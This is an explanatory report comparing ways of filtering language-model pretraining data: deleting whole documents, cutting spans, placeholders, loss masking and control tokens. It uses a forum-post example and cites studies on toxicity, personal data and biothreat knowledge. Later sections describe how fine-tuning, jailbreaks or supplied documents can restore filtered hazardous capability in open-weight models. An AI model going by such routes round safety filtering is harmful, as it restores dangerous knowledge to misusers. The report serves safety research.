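# Filtering pretraining data: masking offending spans versus deleting whole documents

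## Five things a developer can do with an unwanted passage

Filtering pretraining data means changing the text a language model is trained on so that it learns or produces less of some unwanted kind of material. That material often appears in a document that is otherwise worth keeping. The developer can discard the whole document or choose a less drastic option, and what the model learns depends on the choice.

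A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the long first stage of its training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. This text is the pretraining corpus. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and decline some requests, but most of what it knows comes from the corpus.

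Training also uses the model's predictions to measure its error. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. This procedure doesn't distinguish text worth imitating from other text, so it treats an insult the same way as a repair instruction.

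### What developers filter, and how they find it

Toxic language is the oldest target. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, follow earlier work in defining it as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that might drive someone out of a discussion. They also filter for personal data such as email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, because models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. A more recent target is hazardous knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, looked for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the training data of Anthropic's models. Researchers with smaller budgets often study a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*,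 try to keep a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology, since models of the size they could afford show no measurable skill at anything dangerous.

These materials differ in length and in how easily they can be separated from the surrounding text. An email address takes up a few tokens, and a simple pattern-matching rule finds it. An insult may fill one sentence. Hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate because, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) points out, it shares vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with the benign science around it.

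For anything subtler than an email address, developers usually rely on a classifier, a smaller program that scores how likely a document, sentence or single token is to be unwanted. The filter flags whatever scores above a threshold the developer picks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) save computation by running a keyword list first and, in one version of their filter, sending only documents with at least two listed terms to the classifier.

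A classifier's threshold can greatly affect how much text is removed. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, compares two thresholds for its classifiers of hateful and sexual content. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Its developers chose 0.4 because they needed the volume of text.

A filter's precision is the share of flagged text that is unwanted, and its recall is the share of unwanted text that it flags. Raising the filter's threshold generally improves precision and lowers recall. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports both for a single classifier of medical documents. At a strict threshold, its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.51; at a loose one, precision fell to 0.45 and recall rose to 0.99. In a corpus with 1,000 medical documents, the strict threshold would flag about 540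 documents, some 30 of them wrongly, and miss 490 medical ones. The loose threshold would miss only 10 but flag 2,200 documents, 1,210 of them wrongly. A common compromise is the threshold with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which for this classifier would still have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

Which error is worse depends on what the developer does next. Glarou and Jaggi used the loose cut-off to decide what to delete, since a model can learn quickly from a few documents that the filter misses. They used the strict one to pick documents for a harsher treatment, in which training actively pushes the model away from predicting the text, and every false alarm would damage knowledge they meant to keep. O'Brien and colleagues also over-filter on purpose. Rathi and Radford mostly use the F1 threshold, as a fair balance between the two errors.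 The effect of a false alarm also varies among the five methods described next, from losing a whole document to putting a wrong label on one sentence.

### One forum post, five treatments

Take a short forum post about a dripping tap.

> The tap drips because the washer has worn out. Only an idiot would call a plumber for this. Turn off the water and fit a new washer.

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags the middle sentence. That sentence is the offending span, the run of tokens within a longer document that the filter marks as unwanted. If we count each word as one token and ignore punctuation, the post has 27 tokens and the insult occupies positions 10 to 18. Without filtering, the model learns to predict all 27.

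**Document deletion** removes the whole post from the corpus. To train filtered and unfiltered models on equal amounts of data, O'Brien and colleagues make slightly more than one pass through their filtered corpus, and Chen and colleagues draw on a larger initial pool. Whether this post is deleted depends on the rule. Korbak and colleagues average the scores of a document's sentences, so the post, with toxicity scores of 0.01, 0.97 and 0.01, averages 0.33. If the same insult were in a post of thirty sentences, the average would drop to about 0.04, which may well pass the filter. A rule that deletes a document for any flagged sentence would remove both posts.

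**Span removal** cuts the insult and joins what is left.

> The tap drips because the washer has worn out. Turn off the water and fit a new washer.

Deleting the passage and joining the text around it leaves no trace of the cut. *Dolma* removed toxic sentences from web text this way. The joined text happens to read well here, but it would read less well if the last sentence had begun with "Instead", which would have nothing to refer to.

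**Placeholder substitution** replaces the offending text with a neutral special token, which is an entry in the model's vocabulary that the developer reserves for such purposes.

> The tap drips because the washer has worn out. HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN Turn off the water and fit a new washer.

Rathi and Radford replace flagged tokens this way and leave the placeholders out of the loss. Their classifier scores single tokens, so it might flag only "idiot" in a case like this one, and the remark that the job needs no plumber would remain. For personal data, developers tend to use a marker that names what it replaced. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a set of open multilingual models, describes such markers for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers. A developer who inserts a marker without excluding it from the loss also trains the model to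 write the marker.

**Loss masking** leaves the post as it was. The italics below show the part that the model reads but does not learn to predict.

> The tap drips because the washer has worn out. *Only an idiot would call a plumber for this.* Turn off the water and fit a new washer.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) applies loss masking to toxic posts from Reddit. The method sets the loss on risky tokens to zero but keeps them as context, so the model still sees an insult when it learns to predict the text that follows.

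A **control token** is a special token that labels the text after it. Korbak and colleagues put one of two control tokens before each sentence, depending on the sentence's score.

> GOOD The tap drips because the washer has worn out. BAD Only an idiot would call a plumber for this. GOOD Turn off the water and fit a new washer.

The model learns to predict every word, including the insult, but it learns to predict the insult after the label BAD. To get inoffensive text later, the developer starts the output with the label GOOD and blocks the model from generating BAD. Lee and colleagues use a single label, place it only before hazardous sentences, and leave it out when the model is in use.

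Developers can combine these methods within one corpus. *Dolma* cut toxic sentences, replaced personal data with markers in web documents that had five or fewer such items, and deleted web documents that had more. The replacements affected 0.02% of documents and the deletions 0.001%. In its Reddit data, where many posts are short, *Dolma* deleted any post that contained personal data. *Apertus* used markers and also deleted the 5% of documents that scored as most toxic in each of nine languages.

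### The two roles of a token

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, offer a notation that makes the differences exact. Every token enters training in two ways. In its target role, the model learns to predict the token from the text before it. In its context role, the model reads the token while learning to predict the text after it. Yuan and colleagues write the text to read as a context stream $c$ and the text to predict as a target stream $y$. Training then minimises

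$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; c, y) = \sum_{i} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_{<i}).$$

Here $y_i$ is the token to predict at position $i$, $c_{<i}$ is the context stream before that position, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. In ordinary training both streams are the same text, $c = y = x$, but they can differ. A developer could leave "washer" in the context stream and put "window" at the same position in the target stream, or the other way round. Yuan and colleagues do this with deliberately corrupted text and find that a wrong token chosen to fit the preceding words does less damage than a random token when it is in the target stream, but more when it is in the context stream.

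A token affects both its own loss and the losses of later tokens. The word "idiot" is at position 12, and its own loss is the negative logarithm of its probability given the eleven words before it. That loss doesn't depend on anything after position 12, or on how the model uses "idiot" as context. That use affects how well the model predicts later tokens, starting with "would", then "call", and eventually "Turn".

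Loss masking makes the point concrete. Let $m_i$ equal 1 inside the offending span and 0 elsewhere. The objective becomes

$$\sum_{i} (1 - m_i)\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\bigr].$$

The terms for positions 10 to 18 disappear. The nine terms for "Turn off the water and fit a new washer" remain, and each has the insult in its context. The table shows what each method does to the two streams.

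| Method | Context stream | Target stream | Words the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | Whole post | Whole post | 27 |
| Document deletion | Post absent | Post absent | 0 |
| Span removal | Insult absent | Insult absent | 18 |
| Placeholder substitution | Placeholders instead of the insult | No target at the insult | 18 |
| Loss masking | Unchanged | No target at the insult | 18 |
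| Control token | Labels added | Words unchanged | 27 |

In the versions shown here, span removal, placeholder substitution and loss masking all train the model to predict the same 18 words. They differ only in what the model reads just before the last nine: the end of the first sentence with span removal, a row of placeholders with placeholder substitution, and the insult itself with loss masking. Any difference between the resulting models must therefore come from this difference in context.

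A developer who uses control tokens also chooses whether to train the model to predict the label itself. Korbak and colleagues include the label in the training objective, so their model also learns to predict when an offensive sentence is likely to follow. Lee and colleagues exclude it, so their model never learns to produce the label.

### "Masking" and "removal"

The papers use "masking" and "masked" in different senses. *Dolma* uses "masking" for replacing personal data with a marker, so the original never reaches the model. Wang and colleagues use "masked" for text that stays in the model's input but has its loss set to zero. Jurafsky and Martin describe a third, older usage, in which the hidden word is the target that masked language models such as BERT learn to predict from the words on both sides.

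"Removal" is also used inconsistently. *Dolma* uses it for both cutting a sentence and dropping a document. Rathi and Radford use it only for replacing tokens with a placeholder, and they count loss masking as a kind of filtering even though it leaves the text in the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi describe the "removal variant" of Rathi and Radford's method as both replacing tokens and masking the loss on them.

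The rest of this report uses the five names as the table defines them, even when a paper calls its method something else. "Masking" always appears with a qualifier, and the procedure that Rathi and Radford call "removal" is called "placeholder substitution" here.

### Where the methods part

The methods differ in their effect on latent knowledge, which is what a model has learned of the filtered content and could reveal under questioning, probing or further training, whether or not it shows it by default. A model trained with a control token still learns to write the insult, along with a cue for when to do so. Deleting the document prevents the model from learning anything from that post, though it may learn the same thing from copies the filter missed. Latent knowledge matters most for hazardous subjects, especially when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then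 train the model further.

A model needs recognition, the ability to tell that a text belongs to the filtered kind, to moderate a forum or refuse a dangerous request. This is a reason to keep some of that text in the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that a developer who discards all toxic text leaves the model badly prepared for toxic input.

Toxic output is a separate matter, since a model may recognise insults well and seldom write them. The flagged words' role as prediction targets affects it most directly. Deletion, span removal, placeholder substitution and loss masking all stop training the model to produce those words. With a control token, that training continues, and the developer relies on the label to keep the words out of ordinary use.

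Filtering can also affect general capability, which is how well the model does at everything the filter was supposed to leave alone. Deleting the whole forum post removes nine insulting words but also eighteen good ones about washers. Cutting only the insulting span keeps those eighteen words but may leave text that is no longer coherent.

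## The case for deleting the whole document

Developers who delete the whole forum post accept the loss of its eighteen good words. They reason that a model can't learn from text it never reads. With loss masking, the model still uses the insult as context for predicting other words, and with a control token it also learns to predict the insult. Chen and colleagues object to control tokens because the model still acquires the harmful knowledge, and a user may be able to extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

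Removing a span or replacing it with a placeholder also keeps it out of both the model's input and its training targets. The case for deleting the whole document instead therefore depends on the surrounding sentences often containing the same knowledge. Suppose a developer wanted a model that knew nothing about plumbing, and the filter caught only "fit a new washer" in a post about a dripping tap. The post would still explain that a worn-out washer makes the tap drip, which is most of what a reader needs to work out the repair.

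Glarou and Jaggi offer some indirect evidence for this premise. After deleting medical documents, they also trained small models to predict medical text badly. When they targeted whole documents, undoing the effect took 3.05 times as much fine-tuning (further training on a chosen body of text) as after deletion alone. When they targeted only the medical tokens, it took 2.43 or 2.94 times as much, depending on how they picked the tokens. They suspect that mislabelled tokens account for part of the difference, which would itself be a reason to prefer document labels.

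Labeling whole documents also takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues screened over 400 million documents, and even their most compute-intensive filter used only 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The model had 6.9 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the largest one in which Glarou and Jaggi tested placeholder substitution. O'Brien and colleagues also targeted biology that borders on weapons research, whereas Rathi and Radford worked with ordinary medicine.

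### What the filtered models failed to learn

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology relevant to biological threats. The final list had 6,178 terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be treated as suspect. The strong version of the filter deleted all the suspect documents. The weak version did the same for most of pretraining, but in the last stage, a run of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text, it deleted only the suspect documents that a classifier also flagged. This reduced deletions in that stage from 9.36% of documents to 4.96%.

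The researchers tested for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model is never shown the options side by side, and the option it rates most probable counts as its answer. The general benchmarks were MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

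| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the options are scored separately, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. When the options are shown, their lead over chance is half the unfiltered model's or slightly more. Some of that lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to explain the drop, because extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each.

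Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, found a smaller effect. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. At the filtering threshold they chose, accuracy on hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on MMLU, code and prose showed no significant drop. But the unfiltered model, which they describe only as medium-sized, had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

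Their experiment also casts some doubt on the accuracy of document labels, because it suggests that high accuracy on artificial test documents doesn't guarantee a good filter for real ones. They tried six kinds of classifier and scored all but one, a simple search for listed names, on documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of the forbidden content, which reached an F1 score of 0.96 but cost too much to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94, and they used that one. When they added Sonnet as a second check on the small model's choices, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on the hazard questions.

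Labelling errors matter much less for protein language models, which read a protein as a string of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden ones. A public taxonomy records which proteins come from viruses, so no classifier is needed to identify them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, deleted viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. In one test, they measured the rank correlation between a model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with it.

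When Maiwald and colleagues deleted only some groups of viruses from a mid-sized model's data, the loss in performance was largely confined to those groups. This supports the basic premise of deletion, since the model did not readily infer the missing material from related material. The loss varied widely, though, and a single family of viruses accounts for most of it. Working with text, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise found that larger filtered models learned the excluded subject less well, while their performance on other subjects held steady.

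These results all concern knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that deletion works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A model can be rude, for example, without having learned any rare information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

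### What takes the place of deleted documents

After deleting documents from a corpus, developers add other text so that the filtered and unfiltered models train on the same amount. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether a lower hazard score came from missing knowledge or from less training.

Deletion also changes the mix of subjects, which is harder to repair. In the last training stage of *Deep Ignorance*, most of the deleted documents came from a collection of about 31 million academic papers. The strong filter deleted about 8.3 million of the 89 million documents in that stage. If nearly all of the deleted documents were papers, the filter removed about a quarter of the collection. Refilling the corpus with ordinary web pages would restore the number of tokens but leave the model with much less science, including less of the harmless biology the developer wanted it to learn.

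O'Brien and colleagues therefore refilled the weakly filtered corpus with documents that the classifier had cleared even though they contained the listed keywords. This is a form of upsampling, which gives one kind of document a larger share of training than it would otherwise have. A cleared document might use the same vocabulary as a deleted paper to explain how the immune system works. Training on more such documents keeps the share of scientific text about the same and gives the model another source for the benign knowledge in the deleted papers.

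The scores are consistent with a benefit. Compared with the unfiltered model, the strongly filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU and the weakly filtered one lost 0.1. But the weak filter also deleted fewer documents, which could explain some of the difference, and a difference of this size between single training runs could be partly chance.

The team also tried adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazard-related papers so that the advanced biology was wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This was not convincingly better than deletion alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazard questions. The researchers suspect that text that sounds like biology, even when false, helped the models exploit cues in the test.

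### The charge of bluntness

Deletion discards good text along with bad, which is the usual complaint about it. Random samples of what the weak filter removed include a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much more lenient classifier threshold, which deleted 0.94% of pretraining documents. The keyword list alone deleted 8.42%, so most of what it removed was probably harmless. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also criticises the filter for removing many benign documents.

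Defenders reply that losing a few per cent of a huge corpus hardly matters. The strong filter lowered the average general score by about half a point, and the weakly filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues tested over-removal more cleanly. Using a 650-million-parameter model, they compared a filter that deleted 0.11% of the protein entries with one that deleted 4.8%. The broader filter did about 1.6 times as much damage to predictions for viral proteins but barely changed predictions for other proteins.

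This reply is convincing for broad ability, but less so for subjects close to the deleted one. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering individual tokens gives a better trade-off than deleting documents. Standard benchmarks may also fail to detect the loss of an obscure subject or of minority dialects, which toxicity filters can thin out. Anthropic raises the harder problem that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

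Discarded text may also be more useful to larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a pool of web text with subsets that standard quality filters had selected from it. With a large enough model and enough training, the full pool gave better results than every subset. Those filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text, so they removed far more than a hazard filter does. The result suggests that text a filter rejects can still be useful, but it doesn't show that deleting 5% would hurt a model.

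### How long the ignorance lasts

For developers who publish their weights, the main attraction of deletion is tamper resistance, meaning how much further training an adversary would need to restore the filtered capability. Anyone with the weights can remove a refusal added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' tamper resistance by fine-tuning them for 10,000 parameter updates on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, including some that the benchmark's questions were drawn from. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

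One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid it. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not change their hazard scores, as one would expect if the knowledge was missing rather than suppressed.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They put more weight on the difficulty of obtaining good data. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. For proteins, most of the relevant data is public, and restoring the lost performance of their largest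 protein model took at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

Other measurements of how much further training it takes to undo filtering vary widely. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens from the filtered subject to catch up with an unfiltered one, against 13 million for a model that had supposedly unlearned the subject after training. In Glarou and Jaggi's model of about one billion parameters, 0.10 million tokens of medical papers were enough to undo document deletion, and 0.23 million to undo placeholder substitution.

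Part of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. A model can regain some of that ability by learning how such papers are written, whereas the questions in *Deep Ignorance* test particular facts. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because *Beyond Data Filtering* also measured prediction and got a figure hundreds of times higher. The studies also disagree about scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* found that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning more strongly, but Glarou and Jaggi saw no such gain from deletion alone. In their study, the tokens needed fell slightly, from 0.13 million in the smallest model to 0.10 million in the largest.

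In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the models' weights in a mathematically equivalent form and found that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model's advantage could then disappear or reverse. Missing information therefore can't be the only reason for the slower recovery. The 10,000-step figure comes from one set of attacks, and other attacks might succeed sooner.

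There is little evidence from commercial models. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a finding that this filtering was ineffective, and notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about this.

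### When the information is in the prompt

Deletion keeps facts out of the weights, but it doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the team recommends combining it with deletion. Even the combination failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

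How much this matters depends on what the model adds. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so a model that only repeats the paper gives limited help. A more capable model could explain the paper or combine it with others. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, calls filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models improve.

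The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted researcher is using it.

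## The case for cutting or replacing only the offending span

Deleting whole documents loses any good text in the documents removed and leaves any unwanted text in the documents that pass the filter. Developers who filter smaller units hope to reduce both errors.

In the web corpus Rathi and Radford used for their medical experiments, their document classifier labeled 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Their token classifier labeled more than a tenth of the tokens as medical in 37% of all documents. In a sample of 1,000 documents, deletion would remove 180, including a lot of text about other subjects, and leave at least 190 that were more than a tenth medical. Only about 230 of the original 1,000 would contain no medical tokens, and that figure is probably too low because a classifier that checks every token of a long document will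 mislabel some as medical.

### Learning from scraps

Deleting whole documents can leave fragments of the unwanted material in the documents that remain. How much these fragments matter depends on what a model can learn from them. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its training documents were in English, but some contained a few words of French, such as the quoted saying "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". GPT-2's developers found that the model showed some basic French when given a suitable prompt. A filter that deleted French documents would have kept those pages because they were almost entirely English.

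Rathi and Radford also cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who used influence functions to estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of its training data had counted for slightly more or less. Grosse and colleagues made these estimates for single tokens instead of whole documents, and found that tokens in the same document can differ greatly in their influence on a given output. If a few tokens account for most of a document's effect, removing them should achieve most of what deleting the whole document would.

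French is a favourable example, though, because French words are easy to tell from English ones and the English around them teaches no French. But in a post about a dripping tap, the sentences around the repair instruction teach much of the same plumbing. The GPT-2 case also counts against a careless span filter, because if a model can learn from scraps, it can learn from the ones the filter misses.

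The influence estimates indicate that some tokens matter more than others, but not that the important ones are those a subject classifier would flag. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this. They look for tokens that contain medical knowledge, as a stand-in for tokens that make a model better at medicine. Some tokens may make a model better at medicine without containing medical knowledge, and some medical tokens may make little difference.

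### What remains where the span was

Span removal and placeholder substitution both keep the unwanted words from the model but leave different text behind. Suppose the post about the tap ended with "Ring me on 555 0142 for a free washer", and the phone number took up four tokens. The table shows several ways to remove the number, including a related method that replaces it with an invented one.

| Treatment | What the model reads | Position of "for" | What the text reveals about the gap |
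|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring me on 555 0142 for a free washer | 8 | No gap |
| Span removal | Ring me on for a free washer | 4 | Only the broken grammar |
| One neutral placeholder per token | Ring me on HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN HIDDEN for a free washer | 8 | Its place and length |
| One typed marker per span | Ring me on PHONE for a free washer | 5 | Its place and kind |
| Invented value | Ring me on 555 0167 for a free washer | 8 | Nothing |

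Span removal damages grammar least when the developer cuts whole sentences. A cut inside a sentence leaves broken text, and the model learns to write "on for" where a noun belongs between the two words. A marker that names the type of content removed, such as "[phone number]", avoids this by filling the noun's place. A neutral placeholder fills it too, but doesn't show whether a phone number, a name or an insult is missing.

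Cutting a span also makes the words on either side of it look closer together than they were in the original, and language models use the relative positions of tokens when they predict. Replacing each token with its own placeholder preserves the distances, but uses some computation on tokens the model doesn't learn to predict. Rathi and Radford train on windows of 2,048 tokens. If 400 of those were placeholders, the computer would still process the whole window, but the model would learn from only about 1,650 predictions. If the span were removed instead, other text could fill those 400 places.

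Removing a span without marking the gap can also teach the model the wrong sequence of sentences, since the next sentence may be an answer to the one removed. A placeholder at least lets the model treat the text on either side as interrupted.

Web corpora already contain many cuts. An early step in the *Dolma* pipeline removed about 70% of paragraphs as duplicates, and models trained on the result still learned to write coherent English. But most of those paragraphs were page headers and navigation menus, so this is little evidence that models tolerate cuts in the middle of an argument.

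Replacing a span with a placeholder has a drawback that cutting it does not. The model learns to continue text that follows a placeholder, but users will never type one. They will type the words it replaced, which the model has not been trained on.

### Whether the model learns to write placeholders

If placeholders counted towards the loss, the model would learn to produce them. In a row of nine placeholders, eight directly follow another, so the model would quickly learn that one tends to follow another and might fill its output with them.

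Rathi and Radford prevent this by leaving placeholders out of the loss. The remaining words then actively discourage the model from writing one. Let $h$ be the placeholder, and let $z_h$ be the score that the model gives it before converting all its scores into probabilities. Wherever the correct next token is an ordinary word $x_i$, the loss changes with that score as follows:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_h}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_i \mid c_{<i})\bigr] = p_\theta(h \mid c_{<i}).$$

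The right-hand side is always positive, so raising the placeholder's score would raise the loss. Training therefore pushes the score down at every ordinary word, and no position in the corpus pushes it up. In one of Rathi and Radford's sample answers, a model trained this way responds to a question about botulism by rambling about cell division, without writing a placeholder. That model had also had chat training, which would discourage stray placeholders.

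With personal data, a developer may accept the model writing the marker, since PHONE is better than somebody's real number. There is some indirect evidence that models use such markers sensibly. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that looks up old support tickets and passes them to a language model. When its developers replaced names and codes in the tickets with typed placeholders, the answers improved on their tests. The model wrote templates with blanks to fill in instead of copying details from somebody else's case. The placeholders were in the prompt, not the pretraining data, so the result may not carry over to pretraining.

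In the same project, false alarms damaged about 3,000 passages. The developers had compiled a list of usernames automatically, and it included two common Romanian words. The system replaced those words throughout the collection for eleven days before anyone noticed.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for preparing post-training data, rejects markers altogether. It argues that replacing "John Smith" with a tag for a person corrupts the document's structure and leads to worse questions and answers when a model generates them from the text. The toolkit instead inserts a realistic fake name, uses it consistently within one sample, and chooses names afresh for the next sample so that nobody can link the two. The text stays natural, but it is now false. That hardly matters for a phone number, but it could for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding falsified biology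 papers often raised their models' scores on hazard questions.

### Personal data and toxic sentences in practice

*Dolma* combines substitution with deletion. Its developers used pattern-matching rules to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in web pages. More accurate detectors would have been too slow for a corpus that large.

The developers deleted pages with more than five matches, instead of inserting markers, because a page full of phone numbers and email addresses is more likely to expose other kinds of personal data that their rules would not catch. A staff directory, for example, might also list home addresses. A high number of matches therefore suggests that the filter has missed something, which is a good reason to delete some documents even when the normal policy is to replace spans. The developers used a stricter rule for code, deleting any file in which a scanning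 tool found secrets such as passwords.

The rule edited 0.02% of pages and deleted 0.001%. If these shares refer to the roughly 3.7 billion web pages in the finished corpus, they come to about 750,000 and 37,000 pages. The researchers also trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens to compare ways of handling personal data, including removal and replacement with markers. The choice made no difference to performance, as they expected with so little text affected. The experiment therefore can't show which method is better when a filter affects a large part of the corpus.

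Toxic language affected far more text, and *Dolma* removed it by cutting individual sentences. Its developers trained two small classifiers on labelled forum comments, one for hateful and one for obscene language. Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1, so moderate changes to the threshold would have made little difference. The much stricter of the two thresholds they tested generally gave better benchmark results, even though it cut about five times as much text. However, this experiment did not compare cutting sentences with deleting whole pages.

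Cutting spans can also interfere with other filters, which may need to see the whole page. *Dolma*'s developers removed duplicate paragraphs last, after filtering for quality and content, because missing paragraphs might disrupt the analysis of a page's content.

Developers of newer models still replace personal data instead of deleting the documents that contain it. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Its developers replaced email addresses and phone numbers with typed placeholders in the text they collected themselves, to keep the surrounding text intact and the document useful for training. They kept separate detection rules for each kind of identifier and checked the rules for false alarms.

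The company Reflection describes its filtering more loosely in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection used automated filters to "detect, remove, or redact" unwanted content, filtered out sexual and similar material, and scrubbed sensitive personal data from the whole pretraining corpus. In describing these safety filters, Reflection doesn't specify which material it cut, which it replaced and which documents it dropped.

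Reflection gives more detail about how it uses the same techniques to clean up poor-quality text. It replaces images and other media in programming notebooks with short text placeholders. When converting PDFs to text, it leaves out pages that are blank, uninformative or full of accidental repetition, and joins the remaining pages in order. If more than 10% of a document's pages contain such repetition, it discards the whole document. *Dolma* also repairs documents locally when they have only a few faults and deletes those with many.

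### Filtering medicine one token at a time

A simple rule can find a phone number but not all the medical words in a web page. Most of Rathi and Radford's method deals with this problem.

They made medicine the forget domain, the subject that the filter should keep out of the model. Biology was the nearest part of the retain domain, which the filter should leave intact. They drew the line mostly by following the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. They counted symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology and virology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or the biochemistry of living things in general. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but any developer who filters a subject needs one, and a token filter has to apply it to single words.

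They trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They had first tried the broader collection it comes from, but even their largest models then did poorly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little medical ability to remove.

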